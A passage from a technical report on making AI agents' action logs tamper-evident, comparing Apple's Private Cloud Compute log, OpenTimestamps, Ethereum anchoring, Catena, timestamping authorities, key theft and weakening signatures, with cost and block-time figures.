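| SCITT service | The service, to apply its policy and keep one history | A registered statement that breaks the policy, or receipts from conflicting histories |

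### Apple's log of AI server software

Apple already uses a transparency log for an AI system on a large scale. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's 2024 design description, *Private Cloud Compute*, promises that the servers will use personal data only to answer the request and that even Apple's staff can't see that data. Users of a cloud service normally have to trust such promises because they can't see which software the service is running.

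Apple publishes an append-only log with hashes of all the code that runs on Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Before sending a request, the user's device gets remote attestation from the servers and compares the attested hashes with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. To use a special version that copied one person's requests, Apple would have to list that version publicly, or the person's device would not send requests to it.

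Apple has promised to publish the software itself for researchers to examine within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when the relevant software updates come out, if that is sooner. Devices may therefore use a release for some weeks before outsiders can inspect it, although Apple can't swap it for a safer version afterwards without changing the hash. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. Apple has released source code for only some of the components, so researchers must study much of the system in compiled form. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

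The log lists software releases, not individual AI actions, and a single release may handle millions of requests. PCC deletes each user's data after replying, and its servers have no general-purpose logging system. This is good for privacy, but if somebody disputed which answer an Apple model had given them, PCC would have no copy of it.

The supplier could likewise list every release of an attested tool gateway in a public log. Giving one customer a doctored gateway would then leave a public entry, but the expert would still need the gateway's own records to find out what the employee and the agent had done.

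All this depends on the attestation being genuine. The security company Trail of Bits argues in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. If Apple were willing to cheat, it might certify a server that only pretended to run the listed software, and the public log would look the same. To reduce this risk, Apple has a third-party observer monitor the checks on new servers. Ernst & Young also examined the claims Apple makes about its controls over server setup in *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026.

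In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system, and attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that an attacker could use to extract user data. That should help against attacks like DDRop, because a forged report from Intel's TDX, which PCC uses at Google, would not be enough if the device also required valid evidence from another vendor. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

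## What a public ledger adds to a timestamp

An expert who relies on a TSA, a printed hash or a witnessed log has to trust particular organisations. Anchoring shifts that trust to a network of thousands of computers that keep copies of the same ledger and whose owners mostly don't know each other. The supplier could anchor its root through a shared service that writes to Bitcoin, or send it to a program on Ethereum or on a cheaper network built on Ethereum.

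### OpenTimestamps on Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps is a free service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016. It combines hashes from many users into one Bitcoin transaction, so the users don't have to pay fees of their own. The supplier would timestamp its 15:00 root as follows:

1. The supplier's software adds random bytes to the root, hashes the result and sends the new hash to two calendar servers.
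2. Each server combines the hashes that arrive within the same second in a Merkle tree and adds the tree's root to a permanent public list, its calendar.
3. The server returns an incomplete proof, which connects the supplier's root to the calendar. The supplier has this within about a second.
4. Over the next few hours, the server combines its recent calendar entries in another tree and puts that tree's root in a Bitcoin transaction.
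5. Once a block includes the transaction, the supplier downloads the rest of the proof.

The complete proof is a list of small operations, such as adding certain bytes or computing a hash. The expert applies them in order to the supplier's root and should get the Merkle root in the 80-byte header of a Bitcoin block. The expert can take the header from their own copy of the ledger, so they can do this check without help from the supplier or the calendars.

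A dishonest calendar operator can't fake an old timestamp, because the proof has to end at a block header that already exists. But the operator could shut down before completing the supplier's proof. Using two calendars reduces this risk, and the supplier no longer needs either one after downloading the complete proof.

Combining hashes works at a very large scale. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used the service to timestamp all 750 million files in the archive.

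### A contract on Ethereum

The Agent Flight Recorder sends its roots to a contract, which is a program stored on a ledger. Ethereum measures the work a transaction requires in units of gas, and the sender pays for each unit at a price that rises with demand. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to their contract on a test version of Base, and each anchor used 91,800 units of gas on average. Base is a rollup built on Ethereum, which means it processes transactions itself and posts them to Ethereum in batches. This makes each transaction much cheaper.

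They then projected the fees, assuming that ether, Ethereum's currency, costs $2,500 and that a unit of gas costs 30 billionths of an ether on Ethereum and 0.01 billionths on a rollup. One anchor on Ethereum would cost 91,800 units of gas × 30 billionths of an ether × $2,500, or about $6.89. The table shows the cost of anchoring 100,000 events at one event per second.

| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Fees on a rollup | Fees on Ethereum |
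|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

An agent working at that speed would produce 100,000 events in about 28 hours. Anchoring every 100 events on Ethereum would therefore cost over $2 million a year. The supplier in the database dispute anchors only once an hour, which would cost about $60,000 a year on Ethereum and $20 on a rollup.

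Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the gas but assumed the prices, and the fees change in proportion to both. At 3 billionths of an ether per unit of gas, the $6,885 fee would fall to $689. The projection also leaves out what rollups such as Base charge for posting each transaction's data to Ethereum. The amount of gas may change too. Chowdhary's *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (2026) reports that Ethereum's next upgrade will reprice gas and is due on a test network on 15 December 2026. The upgrade has no date yet on the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

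### How accurate block times are

The miner who produces a Bitcoin block sets its timestamp. Miners compete to add blocks by solving a computational puzzle, and one of them succeeds about every ten minutes. Szalachowski (2018), in *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps*, gives the two rules that nodes apply to a block's timestamp. It must be later than the median timestamp of the previous 11 blocks and less than two hours ahead of the current time. Nodes used to work out the current time partly from each other's clocks. Since version 27.0 of Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, each node has relied on its own clock.

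When blocks arrive every ten minutes, the median timestamp of the last 11 blocks is about an hour old. A miner can therefore timestamp a block between about one hour early and two hours late, as a contributor to Bitcoin Stack Exchange explains. An early timestamp is more dangerous because it makes the supplier's log look older than it is, while a late one only makes the log look newer.

Suppose the engineer invents the approval at 14:40, and a dishonest miner includes its hash in a block at 14:55 but timestamps the block 14:02. Nodes would accept the block, and the approval would seem to have existed before the deletion at 14:03. The supplier would need to know such a miner, and the miner would have to find a block at the right moment. A miner with 1% of the network's computing power finds one or two blocks a day.

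Moving the clock back further is much harder. In *Bitcoin Timestamp Security*, the Bitcoin engineer Jameson Lopp calculates that a miner would need to produce six of the previous 11 blocks to have much effect on the median. For a miner with 1% of the computing power, the chance of this in any run of 11 blocks is about one in two billion. Producing six blocks in a row could put the median about two hours behind the true time, or more if blocks were arriving slowly. A miner with half the computing power would have a one in 64 chance of producing all the blocks in any run of six. In July 2014 a group of miners called GHash briefly had 51%.

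Todd thinks a Bitcoin block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day.

Ethereum's block times are more precise than Bitcoin's. *Permissionless Blockchains and Secure Logging* (Ge, Sun and Szalachowski, 2019) puts the tolerated range at 15 seconds for Ethereum and two hours for Bitcoin. Ethereum has since replaced miners with participants who deposit ether for the right to propose blocks. It now has one slot for a block every 12 seconds, and the slot determines the block's time. Some ledgers are useless for establishing time. Ge and colleagues found that IOTA, a ledger for connected devices, did not check transaction times at all.

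The supplier also has to wait until other participants are unlikely to replace the block. On Bitcoin, users commonly wait for the block and five more, which takes about an hour. Ethereum blocks normally become final after about 13 minutes. A rollup confirms a transaction within seconds, but the transaction gets Ethereum's protection only after the rollup has posted it to Ethereum and the block containing it has become final. Where a ledger has a moment of finality, Brömme suggests treating it as the time of the anchor.

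### Hours instead of seconds

An anchor shows that the log existed by a certain time. Suppose the supplier submits its root to OpenTimestamps at 15:00, and the transaction gets into a block at 17:20. The expert can conclude that the log existed by about 17:20, allowing an hour or more for error in the block's time. If the customer claims that somebody altered the log at 16:00, the anchor can't rule that out, but an honest TSA's token for 15:00:02 would. The calendar's operator might confirm receiving the root at 15:00, but the expert would then have to trust that operator just as they would a TSA.

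Anchors also don't reliably show the order of events. Brömme points out that fees, batching and network delays affect which transaction enters the ledger first, so a later event's hash can appear before an earlier event's. The order within the log has to come from the supplier's sequence numbers and hash links.

Szalachowski proposes using a timestamping authority (TSA) to check when a Bitcoin block appeared. As soon as a new block arrives, someone gets a TSA token for its header and puts the token's hash in the next block. They then get a second token for the next block's header. The next block must have appeared between the times on the two tokens, because it contains the first token's hash and the second token covers its header. Those times are typically around ten minutes apart. If the first token bears a later time than the second, anyone can prove that the TSA contradicted itself.

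This improves Bitcoin's timekeeping by relying on a time-stamping authority (TSA), which the ledger was supposed to make unnecessary. A supplier that trusts the TSA could ask it to timestamp the log directly.

The ledger is more useful as a check on the TSA. The supplier could get a token at 15:00 and anchor the token's hash on Bitcoin that afternoon. The token gives the time to the second. If the TSA later turns out to be corrupt, the anchor still shows that the token existed by that evening, so nobody could have forged it the following month. The hash that Surety prints in the newspaper does the same job, but Bitcoin adds a new block about every ten minutes. The check works only if the verifier rejects tokens without an anchor. It also leaves a few hours in which a corrupt TSA could backdate a log, which may be enough for the supplier in the database dispute.

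### The ledger compared with the alternatives

| | Public ledger | One TSA | Two TSAs, both required | Witnessed transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can backdate a log | On Bitcoin, a dishonest miner, by about an hour | The TSA, by any amount | Both TSAs together | The log's operator, but not ahead of entries that witnesses have already seen |
| Can the customer find the supplier's rival logs? | Yes, under an account the supplier has declared | No | No | Yes, under a name the supplier has declared |
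| What it takes to show readers two histories | Splitting the ledger | Nothing, since there is no shared history | Nothing, since there is no shared history | Too many dishonest witnesses |
| If the provider closes | Other nodes have copies | Existing tokens remain valid | Existing tokens remain valid | Existing proofs remain valid if somebody kept the signed tree heads |
| What the parties must agree on beforehand | The account, if rival logs matter | The TSA | Both TSAs | The log, the witnesses and the supplier's name |
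| Precision | Hours on Bitcoin, seconds on Ethereum | Often about a second | Often about a second | Depends on how often the log signs a tree head |
| Cost per root | Free through OpenTimestamps, under a cent on a rollup, about $7 on Ethereum | Free or low | Free or low | Low |
| What must be working | The network, plus the calendars or the rollup | The TSA | Both TSAs | The log and enough witnesses |

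The figures for Ethereum and rollups use Bindschaedler and colleagues' price assumptions. For a single root on an ordinary day, the ledger's main advantages are that it limits backdating without a trusted clock-keeper and doesn't depend on any one company to survive. A timestamping authority (TSA) is simpler and usually more precise.

### Parties who never chose an intermediary

Bindschaedler and colleagues' strongest case for the ledger is a dispute between two organisations. One organisation's agent delegates a task to the other's, the resulting action causes harm, and the organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised it. They had not expected a dispute, so they had not chosen a TSA or transparency log that both would accept, and neither trusts a log on the other's servers. If each has anchored its log, an outsider can check both logs against the ledger.

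Of the five methods they compare, only the ledger requires no such agreement. They recommend it only for parties in this position. For an internal audit, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. If two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, they accept that a TSA or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

The ledger's advantage is smaller than the comparison suggests, because a court can accept a timestamp from a timestamping authority (TSA) that the parties never discussed. Under EU law, courts must presume that the time on a "qualified" electronic timestamp is accurate, whichever approved provider issued it. The ledger is therefore most valuable when the parties are subject to different legal systems, or when one of them could plausibly have influenced the TSA.

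The parties may also disagree about whether the ledger can be trusted. A supplier could anchor its log on a small blockchain whose few participants it controls, then rewrite the blockchain's history. Bitcoin and Ethereum are much safer, but someone still has to persuade the court of that.

An anchor from any account can show that a log existed by a certain time, even if the verifier has never heard of the account. To show that the log is the only version, the verifier must also know beforehand which contract and account the supplier declared. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators publish these separately, for example in a signed document. A dated copy in a public archive might prove that the supplier published them before the dispute.

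The parties also need to agree on how to keep and disclose the logs, because the ledger holds only their hashes. Two organisations that can agree on all of this could easily name a timestamping authority (TSA) in the same document.

### 1,024 logs under one root

At 15:00 the supplier knows that its agent has deleted the database, but it may not know which version of events will help it most in court. Perhaps ten yes-or-no facts could matter, such as whether the employee approved, whether the employee withdrew the approval, and whether the agent displayed a warning. Ten such facts allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different logs.

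The supplier's software can write all 1,024 logs in moments, put their hashes in one Merkle tree and anchor the root in a single transaction. Months later, the supplier could pick the log that best fits the other evidence, delete the other 1,023, and give the court the chosen log with an inclusion proof of ten hashes. The proof would be valid, and the court couldn't tell from its hashes that they came from conflicting logs. Twenty facts would require about a million logs, but the ledger fee would be the same.

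Todd describes a smaller version of this problem, in which somebody uses a timestamped copy of a chat to prove what a colleague wrote a year ago. If that person had known at the time which words would matter, they could have timestamped two conflicting copies. Rival logs are therefore more dangerous when the operator can foresee the dispute, as the supplier can once the database is gone.

The Agent Flight Recorder's rule against publishing two roots for the same epoch doesn't catch this trick, because the supplier publishes only one. The verifier also has to require a fixed tree shape. An epoch of 100 events should give inclusion proofs of seven hashes, but a tree with 1,024 versions of each event would give proofs of 17. The verifier should reject proofs of the wrong length, and each event's sequence number should determine its position in the tree. The root can then commit to only one version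 of each event. Alternatively, the verifier can ask for all 100 short records, which don't include the events' contents, and recompute the root from them.

Such checks don't work on an OpenTimestamps proof alone. The proof can have any number of steps, because it passes through trees that also contain other users' hashes. The verifier can't tell another user's hash from a rival log's. The supplier could also submit all 1,024 logs separately for free. The calendars permanently store only combined hashes, so the customer couldn't search them for the supplier's other submissions.

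### One declared sequence

The supplier can rule out some of these tricks by committing to a single sequence of roots. *Catena* (Tomescu and Devadas, 2017) shows how to do this on Bitcoin, using the rule that nobody can spend the same coins twice.

Each Bitcoin transaction creates outputs, which are amounts of bitcoin that a later transaction can spend once. A Catena log starts with a genesis transaction that has one spendable output. The supplier publishes the first root in a transaction that spends this output and creates one new spendable output. The transaction for the second root must spend that new output, and so on. To publish two different roots at the same position, the supplier would have to spend one output twice, and Bitcoin's nodes would reject the second attempt.

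A reader who has the genesis transaction can follow the sequence and be sure that each position contains only one root. In 2016 this required about 35 MB of block headers plus about 600 bytes for each root, compared with almost 90 GB for the whole ledger. *AQUAREUM* (2020), which proposes a different kind of ledger, objects that readers have to fetch every transaction in a Catena log. For a log with hourly roots, that is only about 5 MB a year.

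The reader must check that each transaction spends the previous one. Otherwise the supplier could put two conflicting roots in unconnected transactions and show one to the customer and the other to the court. *Contour* (2017), a later system for publishing hashes of software, requires each transaction to spend an output that only the publisher can spend. This identifies the publisher but doesn't prevent parallel transactions, so a reader would still have to search the ledger for them.

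Catena allows one root at each position but doesn't control what is under the root. A supplier could still put 1,024 logs under a single Catena root, so the verifier also needs to check the shape of the tree.

The problem returns if the supplier opens a second account. Tomescu and Devadas assume that readers already have the correct genesis transaction, and note that one server can run many logs. The supplier could start 1,024 Catena logs, publish one version in each and later tell the court about only one. On Ethereum, it could do the same with 1,024 accounts. This would cost about $2.35 an hour at the fees projected for a rollup, and a supplier choosing between only two versions would need just two accounts.

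The supplier therefore has to name its genesis transaction or account before anyone knows what the dispute will be about, for example in its contract with the customer. Tomescu and Devadas suggest including the genesis transaction in the software that checks the log. They add that users who know when a log began can search the blocks from around that date for a second genesis transaction. That search would probably miss a second log under an unrelated name.

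A transparency log has the same weakness, since the supplier could register rival roots under a second name. Compared with a transparency log, a ledger makes it harder for its operators to show different histories to different readers, but it is no better at revealing that two accounts belong to the same company.

### When the ledger fails

Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same time, and the network briefly has two versions of its latest history. Nodes eventually keep the version with more computational work behind it and abandon the other, which is called a reorganisation. An anchor in an abandoned block usually gets into a later one, so it is only delayed. But a dishonest supplier might use the split to replace one root in its Catena log with another.

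According to Tomescu and Devadas, accidental splits rarely affect more than one or two blocks. By the time they wrote, Bitcoin had gone through three major splits, in August 2010, March 2013 and July 2015, and each reversed transactions that users had considered confirmed. Software bugs caused the splits in 2010 and 2013. During the 2013 split, a user spent the same bitcoins twice at an exchange, but soon returned the money. In 2015, some miners built on blocks they had not checked and lost over $50,000 in rewards.

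Catena's readers store recent roots, so a reader watching during a split would detect a replacement. An expert who arrives months later sees only the surviving version, but by then a new reorganisation is hardly a concern, because a six-month-old anchor on Bitcoin has about 26,000 blocks on top of it.

Miners can also refuse to include a transaction, though on Bitcoin another miner will probably accept it for the fee. Szalachowski's method adds a random value before hashing to hide what it is timestamping, so a hostile miner can't recognise the transaction. This doesn't help a supplier that declares its account to expose rival logs, because everyone can recognise transactions from that account, which makes the supplier easier to censor.

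Many rollups depend on a single sequencer, the system that receives transactions and decides their order. If the sequencer breaks down or its operator blocks the supplier, new anchors stop. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that users can get around the sequencer by submitting transactions directly to the rollup's contract on Ethereum, but they must pay Ethereum's fees and may wait hours for the transaction to go through. Earlier anchors remain valid, but the supplier has longer to alter records it hasn't yet anchored.

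Rollup anchors may also be harder to find years later. Since 2024, rollups have usually posted their data to Ethereum in a temporary form that nodes can delete after about 18 days. If the rollup closed, the expert might need an archive to connect the supplier's root to Ethereum. The supplier should keep its own copy of that evidence or occasionally anchor a root directly on Bitcoin or Ethereum.

Fees are hard to predict over the life of a contract. Tomescu and Devadas calculated a fee of 12 cents per root in November 2016, when a bitcoin cost about $707. At a price of $70,000, the same amount of bitcoin would be worth about $11.50. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using larger batches when fees rise, but this gives the supplier more time to alter records, just as an outage does. To limit that time, the contract could require the supplier to send each root to a TSA and to the customer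 on the usual schedule, and to anchor it once the ledger is working and affordable again.

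## Stolen keys and weakened cryptography

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the right private key. A thief who copies the key, or anyone who calculates it from the public key, can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. An anchored log can depend on several keys, some of which belong to other companies.

| Key | What a thief can forge | Dates the thief can claim | How the forgery would show |
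|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder's signing key | Log entries | Any date, unless the verifier requires an anchor or timestamp | The entry is under no anchored root, or repeats a sequence number |
| Anchoring account | New roots in the supplier's name | From the theft onwards | The ledger has a transaction that the supplier did not send |
| TSA's key | Timestamps for any hash | Any date in the key's life | The TSA has no record of issuing the token, if it keeps records |
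| Transparency log's key | Signed tree heads for a rival tree | Any date, but readers may have saved the real tree head | Two tree heads conflict, or witness signatures are missing |
| Hardware attestation key | Reports that a doctored gateway is running the approved software | From the theft onwards, if the customer sends a new random number each time | Possibly no sign at all |

Someone who steals the key to the anchoring account can also make the supplier appear guilty of misconduct without forging a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the first root published for an epoch should count and that any later one should be treated as evidence of misconduct. The thief could therefore publish a meaningless root a minute before the supplier's hourly transaction, and the supplier's real root would be treated as the evidence. To recover, the supplier needs a way to announce a replacement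 account, such as a separate key that it keeps offline and names in the contract.

The Agent Flight Recorder also has a master secret, from which it derives the encryption keys for all payloads. Someone who stole this secret could read every past or future payload they had a copy of, but could not sign entries or publish roots.

### A key stolen on day 10

Suppose a thief copies the recorder's signing key at 12:30 on day 10, and the supplier finds out at 12:30 on day 40. The supplier anchors a root every hour, on the hour, so 720 anchors go onto the ledger in between. The thief doesn't control the anchoring account, but can insert entries into the records that the supplier anchors.

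Entries under the 12:00 root on day 10, or under any earlier root, keep their value as evidence. The thief can't have signed any of them, because those roots were on the ledger before the thief had the key. Honest entries from the half hour before the theft lack this protection because they were anchored at 13:00, when the thief could already have added entries to the batch.

Entries under the next 720 roots are in doubt, since either the recorder or the thief may have signed them. The anchors still set a latest possible date for each entry. An entry under a root from day 15 existed by day 15, so nobody invented it in response to a complaint that arrived on day 20.

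The thief also can't backdate a new entry past an existing anchor. If the thief writes a false approval on day 25 and dates it day 8, the entry can only appear under a root from day 25 or later.

| What the expert receives | What the expert can conclude |
|---|---|
| An entry under a root from day 8 | It existed by day 8, and the thief did not write it |
| An entry marked day 25, under a root from day 25 | It existed by day 25, but the thief may have written it |
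| An entry marked day 8, under a root from day 25 | It existed by day 25, and the date on it is suspicious |
| An entry marked day 8, under no root | The thief could have signed it yesterday |

Without outside timestamps, the expert could not tell these four entries apart, and the theft would cast doubt on everything the recorder had signed. Hourly tokens from a TSA would distinguish the entries as well as the ledger does.

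So if the database deletion happened on day 8, the theft is irrelevant to the approval record. But the engineer suspected of typing in the approval worked for the supplier and may have been able to use the key all along.

### Establishing when the theft happened

The expert can draw the line at day 10 only if somebody knows that the theft happened then. In 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key dating from 2016 to forge login tokens and read email at the US State Department and other organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. In such a case, a cautious verifier might have to treat every entry the key signed as doubtful and rely on the anchors only for dates.

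The date on which the supplier revokes its certificate can mislead the expert. Adams and colleagues give a procedure for checking a signature whose certificate the owner has since revoked. The verifier accepts the signature if its timestamp is earlier than the revocation. If a thief has the key from day 10 and the supplier revokes the certificate on day 40, this procedure accepts everything the thief signed and timestamped in those 30 days. The supplier has to state that the key was unsafe from day 10, and the expert has to use that date instead of the revocation date.

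A supplier might also falsely claim that its key was stolen, to disown an awkward entry. Adams and colleagues note that the parties' rules can limit how long a signer has to report a stolen key. With a limit of 14 days, an entry signed on day 12 would bind the supplier from day 26, even if a thief wrote it. A longer limit is fairer to a supplier that is slow to notice a theft, but it leaves every signature open to dispute for longer.

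### When an intruder controls the recorder

An intruder who takes over the recorder can make it sign anything without copying its key. The anchors will still go out on schedule and pass every check. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey explain that once an attacker fully controls a machine, nothing it writes can be trusted, and cryptography can protect only what it wrote before.

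Their design protects the earlier entries by changing the key after each one. The recorder and an outside party start with the same secret key, K₁. The recorder uses K₁ to compute an authentication code for the first entry, then replaces the key with its hash and deletes the old one, so that

Kₙ₊₁ = H(Kₙ).

An intruder who breaks in on day 10 finds only the current key. Hashing it repeatedly gives all the later keys, but nobody can run the hash backwards to get the earlier ones. The outside party still has K₁ and can recompute every key to check every code. The intruder can delete entries from before the break-in but can't forge convincing replacements.

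This protects even the half hour of entries that the supplier had not yet anchored. It does not protect against the supplier, which could secretly keep a copy of K₁ and rewrite the log from the beginning. The anchors make such a rewrite detectable, but only for entries up to the most recent anchor.

### A stolen TSA key

A stolen TSA key does more damage to old evidence, because someone who steals it on day 10 can use it on day 39 to sign a token dated day 3. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust any token signed with that key, however old.

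Besides suggesting the use of two TSAs, they suggest that the TSA keep an audit trail of every token it issues. An expert can then look up a disputed token and reject it if it isn't there. The thief must not be able to edit this trail, so the TSA should keep a copy elsewhere or anchor the trail's hash every day.

When a TSA retires a key that has not been compromised, it should revoke the key's certificate and state the reason. Tokens signed before the revocation then remain valid. If the TSA omits the reason by mistake, verifiers have to treat every token signed with that key as invalid, as they might if the key had been stolen.

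### What happened at DigiNotar, DigiCert and Nikon

An intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, made a false certificate for Google's sites on 10 July 2011. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed this one and did not warn the public. Attackers used the certificate to intercept connections to Google, and it reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. A user in Iran reported a browser warning in late August. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

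Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found at least 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. If a hash of the logs had been stored elsewhere, it would have shown which older entries were intact, but it could not have recovered deleted entries.

A stolen transparency log key can do little harm if the log's operator reacts quickly. In May 2020 intruders exploited a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, and gained access to the signing key of CT2, a Certificate Transparency log run by DigiCert. DigiCert saw no sign that they had used the key, but stopped using the log for new certificates.

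Nikon's Z6III camera could sign pictures to show that they were authentic, but nobody needed to steal a key to misuse this feature. A photographer discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would combine an unsigned picture from elsewhere with a new exposure and sign the result. Nikon suspended the signing service and, in September 2025, revoked all the certificates it had issued. Genuine pictures lost their valid certificates too, because a verifier could not tell from a signature whether the camera had taken the picture.

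### Signatures that weaken with age

Better computers and methods can also make a signature forgeable. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit product of this kind. The work was divided among many computers and took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A 1024-bit key is much harder to break, but NIST stopped approving such keys for new signatures after 2013.

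Keys of 1024 bits were common in the 2000s. Somebody who factored a TSA's old key could sign a token today and date it 2005. This would have the same effect as stealing the key, but without a break-in the TSA would have no reason to notice.

Newer kinds of signature may also be vulnerable. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers (NSA, 2026). It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report that the NSA and two other agencies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

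The agencies have not said which algorithms the discoveries weaken. The algorithms that the NSA tells operators to look for include most elliptic curves, a popular basis for short and fast signatures, but not RSA. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very widely used curve, was broken. Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken even when an attack is still impractical.

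In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin also suspects that an AI system has found an attack on some curves, but says the risk is unknown. He takes the continued approval of 3072-bit RSA as a sign that AI has made no comparable progress on factoring. Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

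Official deadlines are getting shorter. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June 2026 order gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to move their most valuable systems off older algorithms. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for phasing out those algorithms.

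An operator can replace a recorder's key with a software update, but the NSA warns that signatures built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update this way. That could affect an attested gateway, since the processor's manufacturer chooses how the chip signs its reports. Intel's reports use P-256, while AMD's use P-384, a larger curve that the NSA still accepts as a stopgap.

### Which parts of an anchor depend on signatures

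An anchor uses both hashes and signatures, and the discoveries reported in December concern signatures. The balance between hashes and signatures differs between Bitcoin, which relies on miners' computation (proof of work), and Ethereum, which relies on votes by participants with deposits, called validators (proof of stake).

| What the verifier relies on | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| The log entry is under the root | Hashes | Hashes |
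| The root is in a particular block | Hashes | Hashes |
| This history is the real one, and not a rival | Hashes, through proof of work | Validators' signatures |
| The root came from the supplier's account | A signature | A signature |

If forging elliptic-curve signatures became easy tomorrow, thieves could empty many Bitcoin accounts and publish new roots in the supplier's name. An anchor from last year would still be good evidence that the log existed then, because a forger would have to redo the computation for every block since. OpenTimestamps proofs would be unaffected because they don't rely on the supplier having an account. The risk to old anchors would be indirect. If the thefts made Bitcoin's price collapse, many miners would switch off their machines, making it easier to rewrite the blockchain's history.

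Ethereum is more exposed. Somebody who could forge enough validators' signatures could use almost no electricity to produce a rival history in which the supplier anchored a different log. Old validator keys carry a similar risk even if the signature scheme is unbroken, because validators who have withdrawn their deposits have little to lose by selling their keys. Nodes that were running at the time would reject a rival history, since they do not reverse finalised blocks. An expert who sets up a new node years later needs the hash of a genuine recent block from a source they trust. With that hash, they can check the older blocks without relying on the validators' signatures.

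Validators sign with the curve BLS12-381, which belongs to one of the families on the NSA's list. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said in early December that this curve was no longer in a "comfortable security range" and might be within reach of nation-state attackers, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026). Ethereum has not settled on a replacement or a deadline. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation said today's computers could attack the cryptography in some privacy apps, but that the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe.

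Hash functions are less vulnerable. Stern's (2026) slides on the NSA's approved algorithms list SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general use but not SHA-256, which Bitcoin depends on. The omission reflects the high margin of safety the NSA wants for secret systems. For signing firmware, the slides recommend a method built on a shortened form of SHA-256.

### Renewing old evidence

A supplier may need its logs for ten years or more, longer than some signature algorithms stay secure. It can solve this by timestamping the old evidence again while forging it is still hard. Haber and Stornetta applied for a patent on extending the life of a certificate in December 1992. RFC 4998 (2007), an internet standard by Tobias Gondrom, Ralf Brandner and Ulrich Pordesch, defines a format for such renewals.

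Suppose the supplier has a token from 2026 that a TSA signed with P-256. In 2027 the supplier gets a second token, signed with a post-quantum algorithm, over the hash of the first. By 2035 anyone can forge P-256 signatures. A forger could make a false token dated 2026, but could not get a 2027 token over its hash. The expert accepts the original because the second token shows that it existed in 2027, when nobody could forge it. If the supplier had waited until 2036 to get the second token, it would not help, since the first token might already be a forgery by then.

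The supplier also has to keep the evidence that the first TSA's certificate was valid. Adams and colleagues advise timestamping old tokens again if authentic copies of the old revocation lists are available, and having the tokens notarised if they aren't.

The supplier could put the hashes of all its old tokens, certificates and revocation lists into one Merkle tree and anchor the root on Bitcoin, which would protect thousands of tokens for the price of one transaction. This is one of the most sensible uses of a public ledger in this field, because a timestamp accurate to within a few hours is enough and the anchor doesn't depend on another signature that will weaken over time. Anchoring can't make tokens with 1024-bit RSA signatures trustworthy if somebody could have forged them before they were anchored.

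When a hash function starts to weaken, the supplier must hash the original logs again with a stronger function and timestamp the new hashes together with the old tokens. It can't do this from the old hashes alone, so a supplier that has deleted its logs can't renew their timestamps.

Hash functions tend to fail gradually. In 2017 researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A supplier that used SHA-1 today could prepare two logs with the same hash, anchor it, and choose between them later. But finding a second log that matches a hash already on the ledger is much harder, and nobody has done it for SHA-1. Logs that suppliers anchored before anyone could make matching pairs are therefore still fairly safe. Adams and colleagues say a TSA should refuse requests that use a hash function it knows to be weak. A public ledger accepts any 32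 bytes, so the verifier has to check which function the supplier used.

### Keys in hardware and keys in pieces

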